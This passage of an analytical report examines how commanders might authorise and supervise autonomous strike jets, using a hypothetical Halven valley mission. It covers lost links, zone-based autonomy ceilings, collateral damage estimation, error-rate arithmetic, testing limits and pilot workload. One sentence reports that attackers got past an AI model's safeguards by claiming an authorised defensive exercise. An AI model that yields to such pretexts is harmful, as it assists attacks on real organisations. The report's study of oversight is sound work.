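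| Attack within 300 metres of a medical site, listed or newly discovered | Commander, with a legal adviser | When the pilot asks | No attack; the pilot warns the transports |
| Attack a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile | Commander | When the pilot asks | No attack; the pilot warns the transports |
| Fire back at a launcher that attacks a jet | Commander, who forbids it | Before take-off | The jet evades and leaves the area |
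| Cancel an approved attack | Pilot or commander | Any time before release | The approval lapses after five minutes |
| Search longer or outside the valley | Commander | Before 0545 | The jets return |
| Give the jets to another pilot | Both pilots, with the commander's consent | Before the first pilot leaves | The jets hold fire |

If nobody answers, the jets do not attack. This protects the people in the clinic but not the wounded on the transports, because an enemy can save the launchers by jamming the radio. The commander can accept that here, since the transports can wait on the ground. The crew of a warship with an anti-ship missile thirty seconds away cannot wait, so some air-defence systems can detect and engage targets automatically. The default when nobody answers should depend on what harm a delay would cause and who would suffer it.

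The arrangement also assumes that the pilot has time to look at each launcher, which depends on how many aircraft one person can supervise.

### When the radio link fails

Most drones still need a constant link to a human operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes Ukrainian and Russian strike teams in which three to six people operate a single small drone, including a commander who decides whether to engage. If the link is lost, most such drones crash or drift off course. A jet with mission autonomy software can keep flying, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do.

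When an air-defence missile battery loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for the weapons and keeps fighting under the existing rules and the last orders received. *JP 3-01* calls this "autonomous operations", though a human crew makes the decisions. An uncrewed jet has no officer aboard to take responsibility, so someone elsewhere has to accept it before take-off.

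Suppose the Halven pilot has heard nothing more about the ceasefire and approves an attack on one launcher at 0540. At 0541 jamming cuts the link to the jet assigned to that launcher. The software must first distinguish a lost link from a short interruption, such as one caused by a ridge, so planners will have set a waiting time of perhaps twenty seconds. After that the jet could return, loiter, continue to the approved target or select a new one.

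Returning home requires almost no assumptions about what the jet was authorised to do earlier. The jet needs a safe route, and American planners already prepare routes for drones that return and land by themselves. But the launcher survives, and the enemy learns that jamming works.

Loitering keeps the jet close in case the link comes back. This makes sense only while the commander still wants an armed aircraft over the valley, which under the order is until 0545. Planners also have to decide whether the pilot's earlier approval still counts once the link returns. The pilot should have to approve the attack again, because he or she may have learned of a ceasefire while the link was down.

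If the jet continues to the launcher, it is still attacking a target that a person selected, so it remains semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. This option relies on the assumption that nothing important will change between approval and impact. That is reasonable for a minute or two, as it is for a missile in flight, but less so with each further minute. Under the five-minute rule, the jet may fire until 0545. If headquarters confirms the ceasefire at 0543, the pilot will know that the attack has to stop but will be unable to stop it. A shorter approval would reduce that risk but make jamming more effective. The commander could allow longer for a bridge because, unlike a launcher, it cannot be moved into a clinic's yard.

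To let a jet select a new target, the commander would have to go much further and approve in advance every attack that fits a description. The software would then identify, commit and engage, steps that doctrine keeps separate for human crews. That would make the jet an autonomous weapon. A commander might accept this over empty sea, against warships of a known type. At Halven, the jets could again attack the gymnasium clinic, as they could under the original instruction, and the pilot could no longer call them off.

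Planners should at least avoid giving a jet wider authority because its communications link has failed. Otherwise, an enemy jammer or a broken antenna could transfer to software the decisions the commander had kept for people. Planners will still be strongly tempted to do so against an enemy who jams often.

### Zones with a ceiling on autonomy

Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), proposes a form of permission meant to remain valid when jamming cuts an operator's link to a drone. Carey starts with Ukraine, where drones make movement close to suicidal in a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. Jamming there routinely cuts these links, and the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres before impact. Where the links still work, operators have more attacks to review than they can properly consider. Carey argues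 that a person who approves a machine's targets in seconds is not exercising judgement.

Under Carey's scheme, commanders would approve places and times instead. Each system would first be given a certified rating for what it can do autonomously, such as attacking one class of target. A commander would then divide the map into cells, classify each by risk, and set a maximum level of autonomy for each for a limited period. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could choose its own targets. In a cell with a hospital, only a more highly rated system could do so, and a lower-rated one would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change mode at a boundary without receiving a message. When its permission ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new permission.

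Armies already regulate force in similar ways. They mark no-fire areas, and they open and close kill boxes over map squares for fixed periods. Carey's version would also let investigators look up who classified a cell, when, and whether the drone had qualified for its rating.

At Halven, the empty upper valley could have a high ceiling and the town a low one, but someone has to keep the map current. If planners last updated it at 0400 and the jets may attack from 0430 to 0545, the information could be 105 minutes old by the end of that period. Shorter attack periods would keep it fresher, but the jets would spend more time in restricted mode, waiting for updates that need a radio link. Carey objects to reprogramming each drone during a mission because jamming can block the message, but jamming can also block a corrected map.

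Carey relies on military staffs, who already collect this kind of intelligence, and accepts that keeping the map right as the battle moves "is the real work". The strike on the Iranian girls' school, which a preliminary investigation blamed on outdated intelligence, shows how badly such work can go. A named person should be responsible for keeping the map accurate. One option is to keep each cell closed until a designated officer has confirmed the protected sites in it.

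Navigation is another source of error, because a jet's estimate of its own position drifts when jamming blocks satellite signals. Carey would not certify a system to operate autonomously in a cell where the system's error could exceed the cell's tolerance. For example, a jet whose position estimate may be 400 metres out cannot reliably stay 300 metres from a clinic.

The scheme also depends on who may raise a ceiling under pressure, and Carey assigns that job to commanders without specifying a rank. People who want a higher ceiling will often have good reasons. The Halven pilot might well ask for one at 0540, with launchers still in the valley and wounded people boarding the transports. Governments feel the same pressure, and Carey cites a British armed forces minister who insisted on a human in the loop but also wanted the option to remove the human "when required".

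A sensible rule would let anyone in the chain of command lower a ceiling, but let only the person who set it or someone more senior raise it. American air defence already has a similar one-way rule, under which regional commanders may declare a higher state of warning than the overall commander has set, but not a lower one. A related 2026 proposal in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, would require a second person to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. Each unit would decide that person's rank and the maximum delay beforehand. No commander should be able to raise a ceiling above a system's certified rating, even when the need is urgent.

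### The gap between authority and action

Zones limit where a jet may act, but they do not ensure that anyone can intervene once it starts. Burak Oktenli, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a gap is opening between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises in the seconds before anyone can step in. He reasons that a system that acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react has acted without authority, and the commander must answer for a decision that no person made. Checking each action separately does not solve this, because moving, scanning and aiming can each look harmless. Commanders cannot rely on safeguards inside the AI either. In a cyberattack on about thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025, the attackers got past an AI model's safeguards by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive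 exercise.

Oktenli would put the check outside the AI, ideally in hardware that the AI does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time, then abort unless it had received authorisation. It could reposition or collect more sensor data without approval, but a strike near protected civilian sites would need a person's explicit approval.

If a commander has permitted a class of attacks, an attack within that permission is authorised even when nobody could have stopped it, so Oktenli's claim about missing authority goes too far. The problem is that the permission may rest on facts that have changed. An external check can verify the time, the position, the number of missiles fired and whether an approval has arrived, so it would catch a jet that exceeded its permission in any of these respects. It would be much less reliable at verifying the type of target,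 because it would need the same recognition software or another program with its own weaknesses. A jet with permission to select targets could attack a launcher beside an unlisted clinic, within the permitted area and time, and the check would find nothing wrong.

A pause also achieves little if the person deciding is unprepared. The Cove article describes an allied AI system recommending a target at 0247, with a confidence score of 0.94. The Australian commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty to advise. The commander spends some of that time finding out whether Australian or allied standards apply, which someone could have settled before the shift began.

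### The pilot or the commander on the ground

Air forces have tried giving the final approval to people in different positions. In the July 2026 missile test, a supervisor on the ground gave it. In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A through simulated combat tasks from the air. In an Australian test in December 2025, an operator aboard an E-7A, a radar and command aircraft, took charge of an MQ-28 Ghost Bat once it was airborne (Boeing, 2025). An F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target, and the drone then received authorisation from the E-7A to fire a live missile, which destroyed the target.

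FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that the Ghost Bat needed only four human commands. Outsiders cannot tell how much each command determined, because Boeing and the Australian government had not released the full control scheme when Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* reported the test. It is clear enough, though, that the fighter identified the target and someone else had the authority to engage it, so the people closest to the target did not make the final decision.

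American doctrine gives some support to letting the pilot authorise attacks. *Counterair Operations* criticises senior commanders who direct missions from outside the cockpit, calling this "seldom, if ever, appropriate" in air combat. The pilot is also nearer to the jets, which usually makes the radio link harder to jam. But the case for deciding from the cockpit is much weaker when the aircraft nearest the target has no pilot aboard. At Halven the pilot stays out of the launchers' range and sees the valley through the jets' cameras, as a commander on the ground could.

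Pilots are also busy. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, who said in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the service connects everything. A commander on the ground has a legal adviser and is more likely than the pilot to know about ceasefire talks or a clinic that opened two days ago. *JP 3-01* gives another reason for keeping authority at a high level, which is that a mistaken attack may escalate a conflict that the pilot sees only in part.

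Under the Halven table, the pilot may therefore authorise attacks on launchers in open ground, where delay matters most and the pilot can see nearly everything relevant. The commander keeps authority over attacks near medical sites, because those decisions depend more on information from elsewhere. That authority should not pass to the pilot if they lose contact, because jamming would then again widen someone's authority.

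The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones in flight, according to Trevithick. Taking control of a drone does not by itself give an operator permission to fire its weapons, particularly in a coalition, where some governments forbid their forces certain kinds of attack. *JP 3-01* advises that the new controller take over only when ready and that both sides rehearse the handover if possible. If the Halven pilot runs short of fuel at 0520, the data link can give a second pilot the jets' positions at once, but the first pilot still has to tell the second that a ceasefire is rumoured and that the commander has kept the decision about the clinic.

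## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The Halven commander lets the pilot approve attacks on identified launchers in open ground, but the software and the pilot will sometimes mistake other vehicles for launchers. The commander can make these mistakes rarer by demanding a higher score or a second look, but more real launchers will then escape. If the commander doesn't decide how many mistakes to tolerate, an engineer in effect does so by choosing the score at which the software labels a vehicle a launcher.

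### The risks a commander trades

The attack may kill families who live in the valley and have no say in the decision. The jets may hit friendly forces, such as an allied patrol whose lorry resembles a launcher. The enemy may shoot down a jet. The mission may fail, leaving a launcher that can hit a transport with forty wounded people aboard. The attack may escalate the war, for instance by wrecking a ceasefire. Delay is also risky, because some of the wounded may die while the transports wait.

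Reducing one of these risks often increases another. If a jet circles back for a second look at a lorry, the pilot is less likely to kill its driver, but the jet spends longer within range of enemy missiles and a launcher elsewhere may drive away. The harms also can't be measured in a common unit. According to Carey's article for the Lieber Institute, David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed that commanders assign weights to the items on a law-of-war checklist and let the machine optimise across them. The weights would record the trade-offs the commander was prepared to make. But because they would be fixed before take-off, they could become wrong if conditions changed during the flight, for example if fog closed the airfield.

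The law of targeting limits the trade without settling it, because it gives no maximum percentage of mistaken attacks.

### Estimating the harm around a target

American forces have a formal procedure for one of these risks. They use collateral damage estimation to predict how an attack will affect civilians and civilian property near the target. Defense Daily reports that the current instruction is classified, but an earlier version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), is public. The method in that version has five levels.

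Suppose a launcher is parked near an inhabited farmhouse. At level 1, an analyst draws a hazard area around the launcher large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If the area contained no civilian building or other protected object, the estimate would be "low" and the analysis would stop. Because the farmhouse is inside the area, the analyst goes on to levels 2, 3 and 4, which shrink it by restricting the attack to certain weapons and fuzes. At level 4, for example, a guided bomb must explode underground or inside the target building. A low estimate still allows some danger. At the first three levels, it means that someone standing unprotected outside the hazard area has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

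If the farmhouse is still inside the area after level 4, the analyst moves to level 5 and uses tables of population density to estimate civilian casualties. The commander compares the estimate with a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If the estimate is higher, the decision goes to a more senior official, who for some sensitive targets is the defence secretary or the president.

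The cutoff determines who decides whether to approve an attack, so it is neither a quota nor a test of legality. With a cutoff of three, an attack expected to kill two civilians could still be unlawful if the launcher had no missiles left. American forces used numerical cutoffs in the air war against Islamic State. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explained that a value of zero meant that aircraft could hit the target with no chance of killing civilians. The Pentagon removed the cutoffs from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. A commander can still require higher approval without setting a number, but subordinates then have to guess more often when they need it.

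The estimate leaves out several things that matter at Halven. It assumes that weapons work as designed, and it ignores people walking or driving past. It also ignores secondary explosions, although a launcher loaded with missiles is very likely to cause one. Because estimates go out of date, an analyst whose newest picture is at least 90 days old must tell the commander about the added risk. When time is short, aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call "a degraded mode".

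The largest omission is the chance of misidentifying the target. The procedure starts from a target that somebody has already identified, but according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. An analyst could correctly predict that a bomb would harm nobody outside the target vehicle, and the bomb could still kill a family if the vehicle was a farm lorry carrying them. Commanders therefore also need an estimate of identification errors for an aircraft that searches for its own targets.

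### How cheap aircraft change the trade

The Joint Chiefs ask commanders to balance risk to the mission, risk to their own forces and risk of collateral damage. Each level of the collateral damage estimate adds restrictions that protect civilians but can make the target harder to destroy or put the crew in more danger. When nobody is aboard, the commander risks losing only the aircraft.

Suppose a low pass over an unidentified lorry would give a much clearer picture but carry a one-in-ten chance of losing the aircraft. Many commanders would refuse to risk a crewed fighter this way, because the pilot could be lost with it. With a $20 million uncrewed jet, the expected loss would be $2 million. More precautions become feasible as aircraft become cheaper, so a commander who could have sent a jet for a closer look will find it harder to justify an attack based on a blurred picture.

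Cheap aircraft can also increase the danger to civilians. A force that can afford more of them will examine more vehicles and probably make more attacks, so the number of wrong attacks can rise even while the error rate falls. A $20 million jet is not expendable when the pilot has only four, but smaller drones come closer to being so. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) promised every squad "low-cost, expendable drones" by the end of 2026. Troops who expect to lose a drone anyway have little reason not to risk it for a second look at a target, but they also have little reason not to attack with it.

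### How many attacks would hit the wrong vehicle

Suppose the jets examine 200 vehicle-sized objects in the valley, of which 10 are launchers. The software recognises 95 percent of real launchers and mistakes 1 percent of other objects for launchers. Under the original instruction, the jets attack everything the software labels a launcher. On average they attack 9.5 launchers (95 percent of 10) and 1.9 other objects (1 percent of 190), so about 17 percent of the 11.4 attacks are wrong.

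A 1 percent false-alarm rate means that the software mistakes 1 percent of the other objects in the valley for launchers. People often take it to mean that 1 percent of attacks will be wrong, but the share is higher because the valley contains 19 times as many other objects as launchers. That share rises when launchers are rarer. If the enemy had only two in the valley, the same software would produce slightly more wrong attacks than correct ones.

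| Case | Launchers attacked | Wrong objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launchers, 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 1.9 | 17% | 0.5 |
| The same, with a pilot who stops half the wrong attacks | 9.5 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 10 launchers, 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 0.19 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 10 launchers, 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 8 | 0.19 | 2% | 2 |
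| 2 launchers, 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 1.9 | 1.98 | 51% | 0.1 |

Cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent does more good than adding the pilot's check, but engineers may have to accept more missed launchers to achieve it. If they did it only by raising the required score, detection might fall to 80 percent. The jets would then make about 1.7 fewer wrong attacks than at the original setting, but leave 1.5 more launchers able to fire on the transports. The choice between those settings depends on how likely a surviving launcher is to hit a transport, whether the transports can wait, and who is likely to be in the wrongly attacked vehicles, none of which a software supplier knows.

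The calculation assumes that the error rates measured in tests hold in this valley on this morning, that the jets have enough missiles, and that the pilot catches half of the software's mistakes and never rejects a real launcher. The figure of half is a guess, since a pilot's performance depends on workload, time and trust in the software. If the pilot also rejected one real launcher in ten, about 1.45 launchers would survive instead of 0.5.

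The calculation also assumes that the jets assess each object only once. If they looked at every object five times, made independent mistakes, and attacked after a single positive result, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1 percent to almost 5 percent per object. Nearly half of the attacks would then be wrong. A commander who hears that software has a 1 percent error rate should ask whether that rate is per look, per object or per attack.

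The calculation counts all wrong attacks equally, although one might destroy an abandoned trailer and another a lorry carrying a family. Even so, it gives the commander an estimate of how many mistakes to expect from the whole mission, which a recognition score doesn't.

### What testing can show

Engineers might say that their software's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent because it has never made a mistake in testing. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests. Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a simple rule to them: after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

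If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The rule's upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

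At Halven, each false-alarm trial shows the software an object that isn't a launcher. The valley contains 190 of these, so 16 flights over similar valleys would provide just over 3,000 trials. But the rule requires independent trials, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states explicitly, and many of these would show the same kinds of lorry from similar angles. If the 3,000 objects came from only 60 vehicle models, and the software was either always right or always wrong about each model, the testers would have just 60 independent trials. The software could then still mistake as many as 5 percent of the models in use for launchers.

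The public record for the American jets is far shorter. The YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A have each fired one missile in a publicly announced test. At the same level of confidence, one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. The companies have other data, including simulations, but outsiders can't use it to check a claimed failure rate.

Test results are even less reliable as a guide to performance in combat. Jamming can interrupt the exchange of data between jets and make their positions less accurate. A failure rate measured with clear signals is a poor guide to performance without them, so testers need separate trials for each important condition. Decoys make failure rates even harder to estimate, because the enemy chooses them to cause mistakes. Once an enemy has found a painted frame that the software labels a launcher, it can build fifty of them. It could also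 put one beside a clinic in the hope of filming an attack.

A software update raises a different problem, because the earlier trials tested the old software. A small change may not affect recognition, but testers have to verify that. They can run recorded flights through the new software overnight, which would catch many new mistakes on old pictures. The Department of Defense memo on small drones calls for a way for frontline troops to make modifications within 24 hours, which leaves little time for new flights. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that Pentagon test policy require repeated testing, digital twins (detailed computer models of a weapon) and continuing advice from users. Digital twins make 3,000 trials practical, but those trials can reveal only failures the model can reproduce. They would miss the painted frame,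 because nobody will have modelled it before the enemy builds it.

### Comparing machines with people

People misidentify targets too. The Joint Chiefs reported in 2015 that most collateral damage incidents came from misidentification, at a time when people made nearly all the identifications. If software makes fewer mistakes than a tired crew looking at the same picture, insisting on the crew's judgement will cause avoidable deaths. This is a strong argument if the comparison is fair, which means the crew and the software must examine the same objects, in the same weather, with the same information and time. The total number of mistakes also matters, because software with half the crew's error rate will still make twice as many mistakes if it examines four times as many objects.

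Even a fair comparison of averages can mislead, because the mistakes of identical machines tend to occur together. In the first Halven calculation, the software averages 1.9 wrong attacks per mission. If the mistakes were independent, most missions would have between one and three. But the same average could come from software that makes no mistakes in nine missions out of ten and attacks 19 farm lorries in the tenth, because farmers there drive a model that it misidentifies as a launcher. A fleet of several hundred jets with the same software could repeat that mistake in many valleys before anyone noticed.

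Correlated errors also make agreement between jets less reassuring. If three jets each had an independent 1 percent chance of mislabelling a lorry, all three would mislabel it one time in a million. If they ran the same software and viewed the lorry from similar angles, all three might mislabel it nearly one time in a hundred. A pilot who sees three matching labels may feel much surer than the evidence justifies.

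The objection is weaker than it first appears, because people's mistakes can also be correlated. Every pilot sent to the girls' school in southern Iran would have received the same outdated intelligence. Crews share training, maps and rumours. Once engineers find a fault in software, they can correct it on every jet, whereas retraining every crew takes months and some will forget. Still, crews vary in ways that identical copies of software do not, and a crew over the valley may include somebody who grew up on a farm and recognises the lorry.

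Correlation is therefore a reason to limit the damage one mistake can do, but not to reject software regardless of its record. Within a mission, an air force can cap the number of attacks allowed before a person looks at the result. It can also install an update on a few jets before the rest. It should set a limit on how bad any single mission can be, as well as on the average, because an average of 1.9 would not show the mission with 19.

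### Delay as a risk

Each of these precautions takes time. At 0500 the Halven pilot can spend ten minutes on a second look without delaying the wounded, because the transports won't leave until 0600. At 0540 the same ten minutes would run past the end of the search and might hold up the evacuation. If doctors expected one patient to die for every two hours of waiting, the commander could roughly estimate the harm from a delay and compare it with the danger to whoever is in the doubtful lorry.

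The Pentagon has told officials to make this kind of comparison for counter-drone weapons, which jam or shoot down small drones. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 under which commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, according to ExecutiveGov. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Officials are to issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Lawyers should normally finish a weapon's legal review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that, under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

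There is a good case for this policy. Drones have been flying over American bases, and an official who blocks a jammer for months leaves the people there exposed without having to answer for it. The department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo does not authorise illegal acts or compromises to public safety and does not change the rules for operating the weapons.

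However, an official who refuses must send a written explanation to a task force, while ExecutiveGov lists no matching duty for one who approves. A cautious official may therefore decide that approving is safer for their career. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. That is sensible for a net launcher, but it may be hard to tell whether a software update counts as a material change without repeating the review.

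None of this applies to strike aircraft. If the Pentagon extended the idea to them, it would have to allow for a difference in who bears the risk. Delaying a jammer endangers the troops who asked for it, whereas rushing a strike mostly endangers civilians, who have no way to make a request. Officials should have to record the risk of acting in as much detail as the risk of waiting.

### Who sets the limits

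Under the 2015 instruction, the president or the defence secretary sets casualty thresholds through the rules of engagement, and regional commanders may set their own if neither has done so. Regional commands also set the requirements for identifying a target. The instruction sets no limit on the share of identifications that may be wrong. For an aircraft such as the Fury, that limit depends on software settings, so a commander should approve those settings as deliberately as a casualty threshold.

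Commanders rely on others to check that the error rates are accurate. The Pentagon's main independent check on weapons testing is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the services' trials. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, citing redundant work, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

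A year later, auditors found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff described taking on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. The warnings came from people whose office had just lost most of its civilian staff, and GAO did not show that any particular weapon had reached troops with such faults. Outsiders are now less likely to find out if one does, because the office has removed all public reports from its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

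The Pentagon has also cut the staff who help commanders foresee civilian harm. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, begun in 2022, placed specialists in regional commands to study civilian life in combat zones, and some of them challenged proposed strikes. According to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Defense One, 2026), which carries ProPublica's reporting, Hegseth asked top commanders in early 2025 about cutting the programme. None chose to abolish it. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The programme still shrank from just under 200 people to around two dozen, and Central Command's team from 16 to one.

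The team had only one person when the United States attacked Iran and hit the girls' school. Senators have asked whether the cuts contributed. The question is reasonable given the timing and the specialists' role in keeping information about civilian life up to date, but nobody has publicly shown that a larger team would have caught the error.

The programme had problems before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that hiring delays and weak guidance had slowed it, and that the department had not fully met any of the programme's 11 objectives by the autumn of 2025. The department had also stopped funding a data system for civilian harm shortly before its planned launch. Without such records, analysts will struggle to tell whether their collateral damage estimates are too high or too low. The inspector general warned that the department might be failing to follow a civilian-casualty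 policy that federal law requires. The department's policy chief disagreed that it needed a plan to ensure compliance.

A Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the department considers civilian protection in all phases of planning, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. In April 2026 the same policy chief proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about a third of its former size, and the commanders supported the idea.

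Oversight of military AI is thin as well. The Pentagon's Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO report, published in October, that surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had found risks in using the systems operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a jet's identifications in service, a commander can't learn that a false-alarm rate measured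 at 0.1 percent has risen to 1 percent.

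## Supervising the aircraft in flight

During a mission, the pilot is often the last person who can catch a software mistake before it kills someone. The Halven commander relies on the pilot to do this by confirming every launcher and approving every attack. To do it properly, the pilot needs enough information about the target, an understanding of how the software behaves, time to think, a working way to stop the jet, and the freedom to refuse. All of these are hard to get in a cockpit under threat.

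### What a supervisor needs

The pilot's information has to include something besides the software's answer. Suppose a jet sends the Halven pilot a blurred picture of a vehicle, with the label "launcher" and a high score. A pilot who can't make out the vehicle can only accept the label or guess. More data won't necessarily help, even if a court might later expect more of a pilot who had it. Lieutenant General Cropsey, who warned in December 2026 about drowning pilots in data, also said mental workload was already "literally overwhelming" operators, according to Trevithick. Cropsey wants the choice of what to shoot to be "largely intuitive", much as a phone hides complex electronics behind a simple screen. That would help a pilot find the right jet and the right button, but it could also make approval feel routine when the pilot should be questioning whether the vehicle is a launcher or a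 farm lorry.

Pilots need to know the software's faults so that they know what to check. A pilot who knows that it confuses launchers with a certain lorry, for example, will look for the lorry's cab. Pilots also need to know exactly what each order makes a jet do, and to learn it again whenever a software update changes it.

Pilots have the least time to review requests when they are in the greatest danger. If a missile warning sounds just as an autonomous jet requests approval, the pilot will deal with the missile first, and then either leave the request unanswered or approve it without reading it.

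Even with a good radio link, a pilot may struggle to stop an autonomous jet quickly. In the first F-22 test with an MQ-20 drone, the pilot gave the drone orders on a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics executive admitted it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. For the next test, in February 2026, engineers replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22 itself.

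A pilot's freedom to reject a target depends on their superiors. If a commander treats each rejection as a failure, pilots will learn to approve. At 0540, with wounded people waiting to board the transports, the Halven pilot will feel pressure to approve even if nobody mentions it.

### How many aircraft one pilot can manage

The US Air Force plans to pair two CCAs with each fighter, though testing suggests that pilots may be able to command more (Military Times, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*, 2026). The F-22 will be the first fighter to command them in service (Trevithick, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, 2026). It has one seat, so nobody else aboard can take over the drones. In 2022, before the CCAs were built, Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, urged the Air Force to make sure that drones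 did not overwhelm the pilots directing them (Losey, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, 2022).

Researchers have since tried to measure the limit. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) had five military helicopter pilots assign tasks to as many as seven drones in a simulator. An eye tracker timed how quickly each pilot could find a named drone on the map. The median time rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 with three, and the researchers concluded that pilots began to lose track beyond two. But the median fell back to 0.54 seconds with four drones, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the pilots weren't flying the helicopter during the test. The study therefore gives only weak support for any particular limit.

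*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), an F-16 simulator study, is much closer to the Halven mission. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each led four drones against enemy air defences. In each mission, which lasted up to 15 minutes, they had to sort five radar contacts into real targets and decoys. In half the missions they also steered around hostile fishing boats. The boats had little clear effect on performance, perhaps because they didn't make the job hard enough. The study suggests that one person can direct four drones when there are only five contacts to judge, but it doesn't show what happens under heavy attack. CAE USA, a simulator and training company, carried out and paid for the work.

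Civil research gives similar numbers for remote operators. Brinkmann reported in Aerospace America that, after tests at NASA's Langley centre, researchers indicated that more than four aircraft per operator would be a problem. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations. In a study funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, single operators managed more than 100 ground and air robots. IEEE Spectrum reported that they were overloaded only 3 percent of the time in one demanding urban exercise. None of these operators was flying a fighter. The gap between four and 100 probably reflects the decisions the operators had to make more than the number of machines they had.

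The number of targets a strike pilot has to check may matter more than the number of jets. In the first Halven calculation, the software labels about 11 objects as launchers in 75 minutes, so the pilot has to check one every six or seven minutes. If the enemy sets out 50 painted frames that fool the software, the pilot has to check one about every 73 seconds. Cheap decoys can therefore use up the pilot's attention as well as the jets' missiles.

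French researchers have tested aircrew at almost that pace. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a low-level route in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds a simulated drone proposed a target, with a picture and a statement about where the target lay relative to a reference point. The aircrew had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct. Half of the statements were false, and on the first flight the aircrew were wrong 48 to 51 percent of the time, about the same rate as guessing would produce.

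Eighteen participants then practised the task on a computer for 45 minutes. The next day their error rate was 25 percent, compared with 43 percent for the 22 who hadn't practised. Both groups reported a similar fall in workload, so how busy people felt was a poor guide to how well they checked.

The error rates show the effect a weak check would have at Halven, although judging a target's position is a narrower task than identifying a launcher. The table adds the pilot's check to the first Halven calculation, assuming the pilot is equally likely to misjudge a real launcher and a false one.

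| Pilot's check | Launchers attacked | Wrong objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1.9 | 17% | 0.5 |
| Wrong half the time | 4.75 | 0.95 | 17% | 5.25 |
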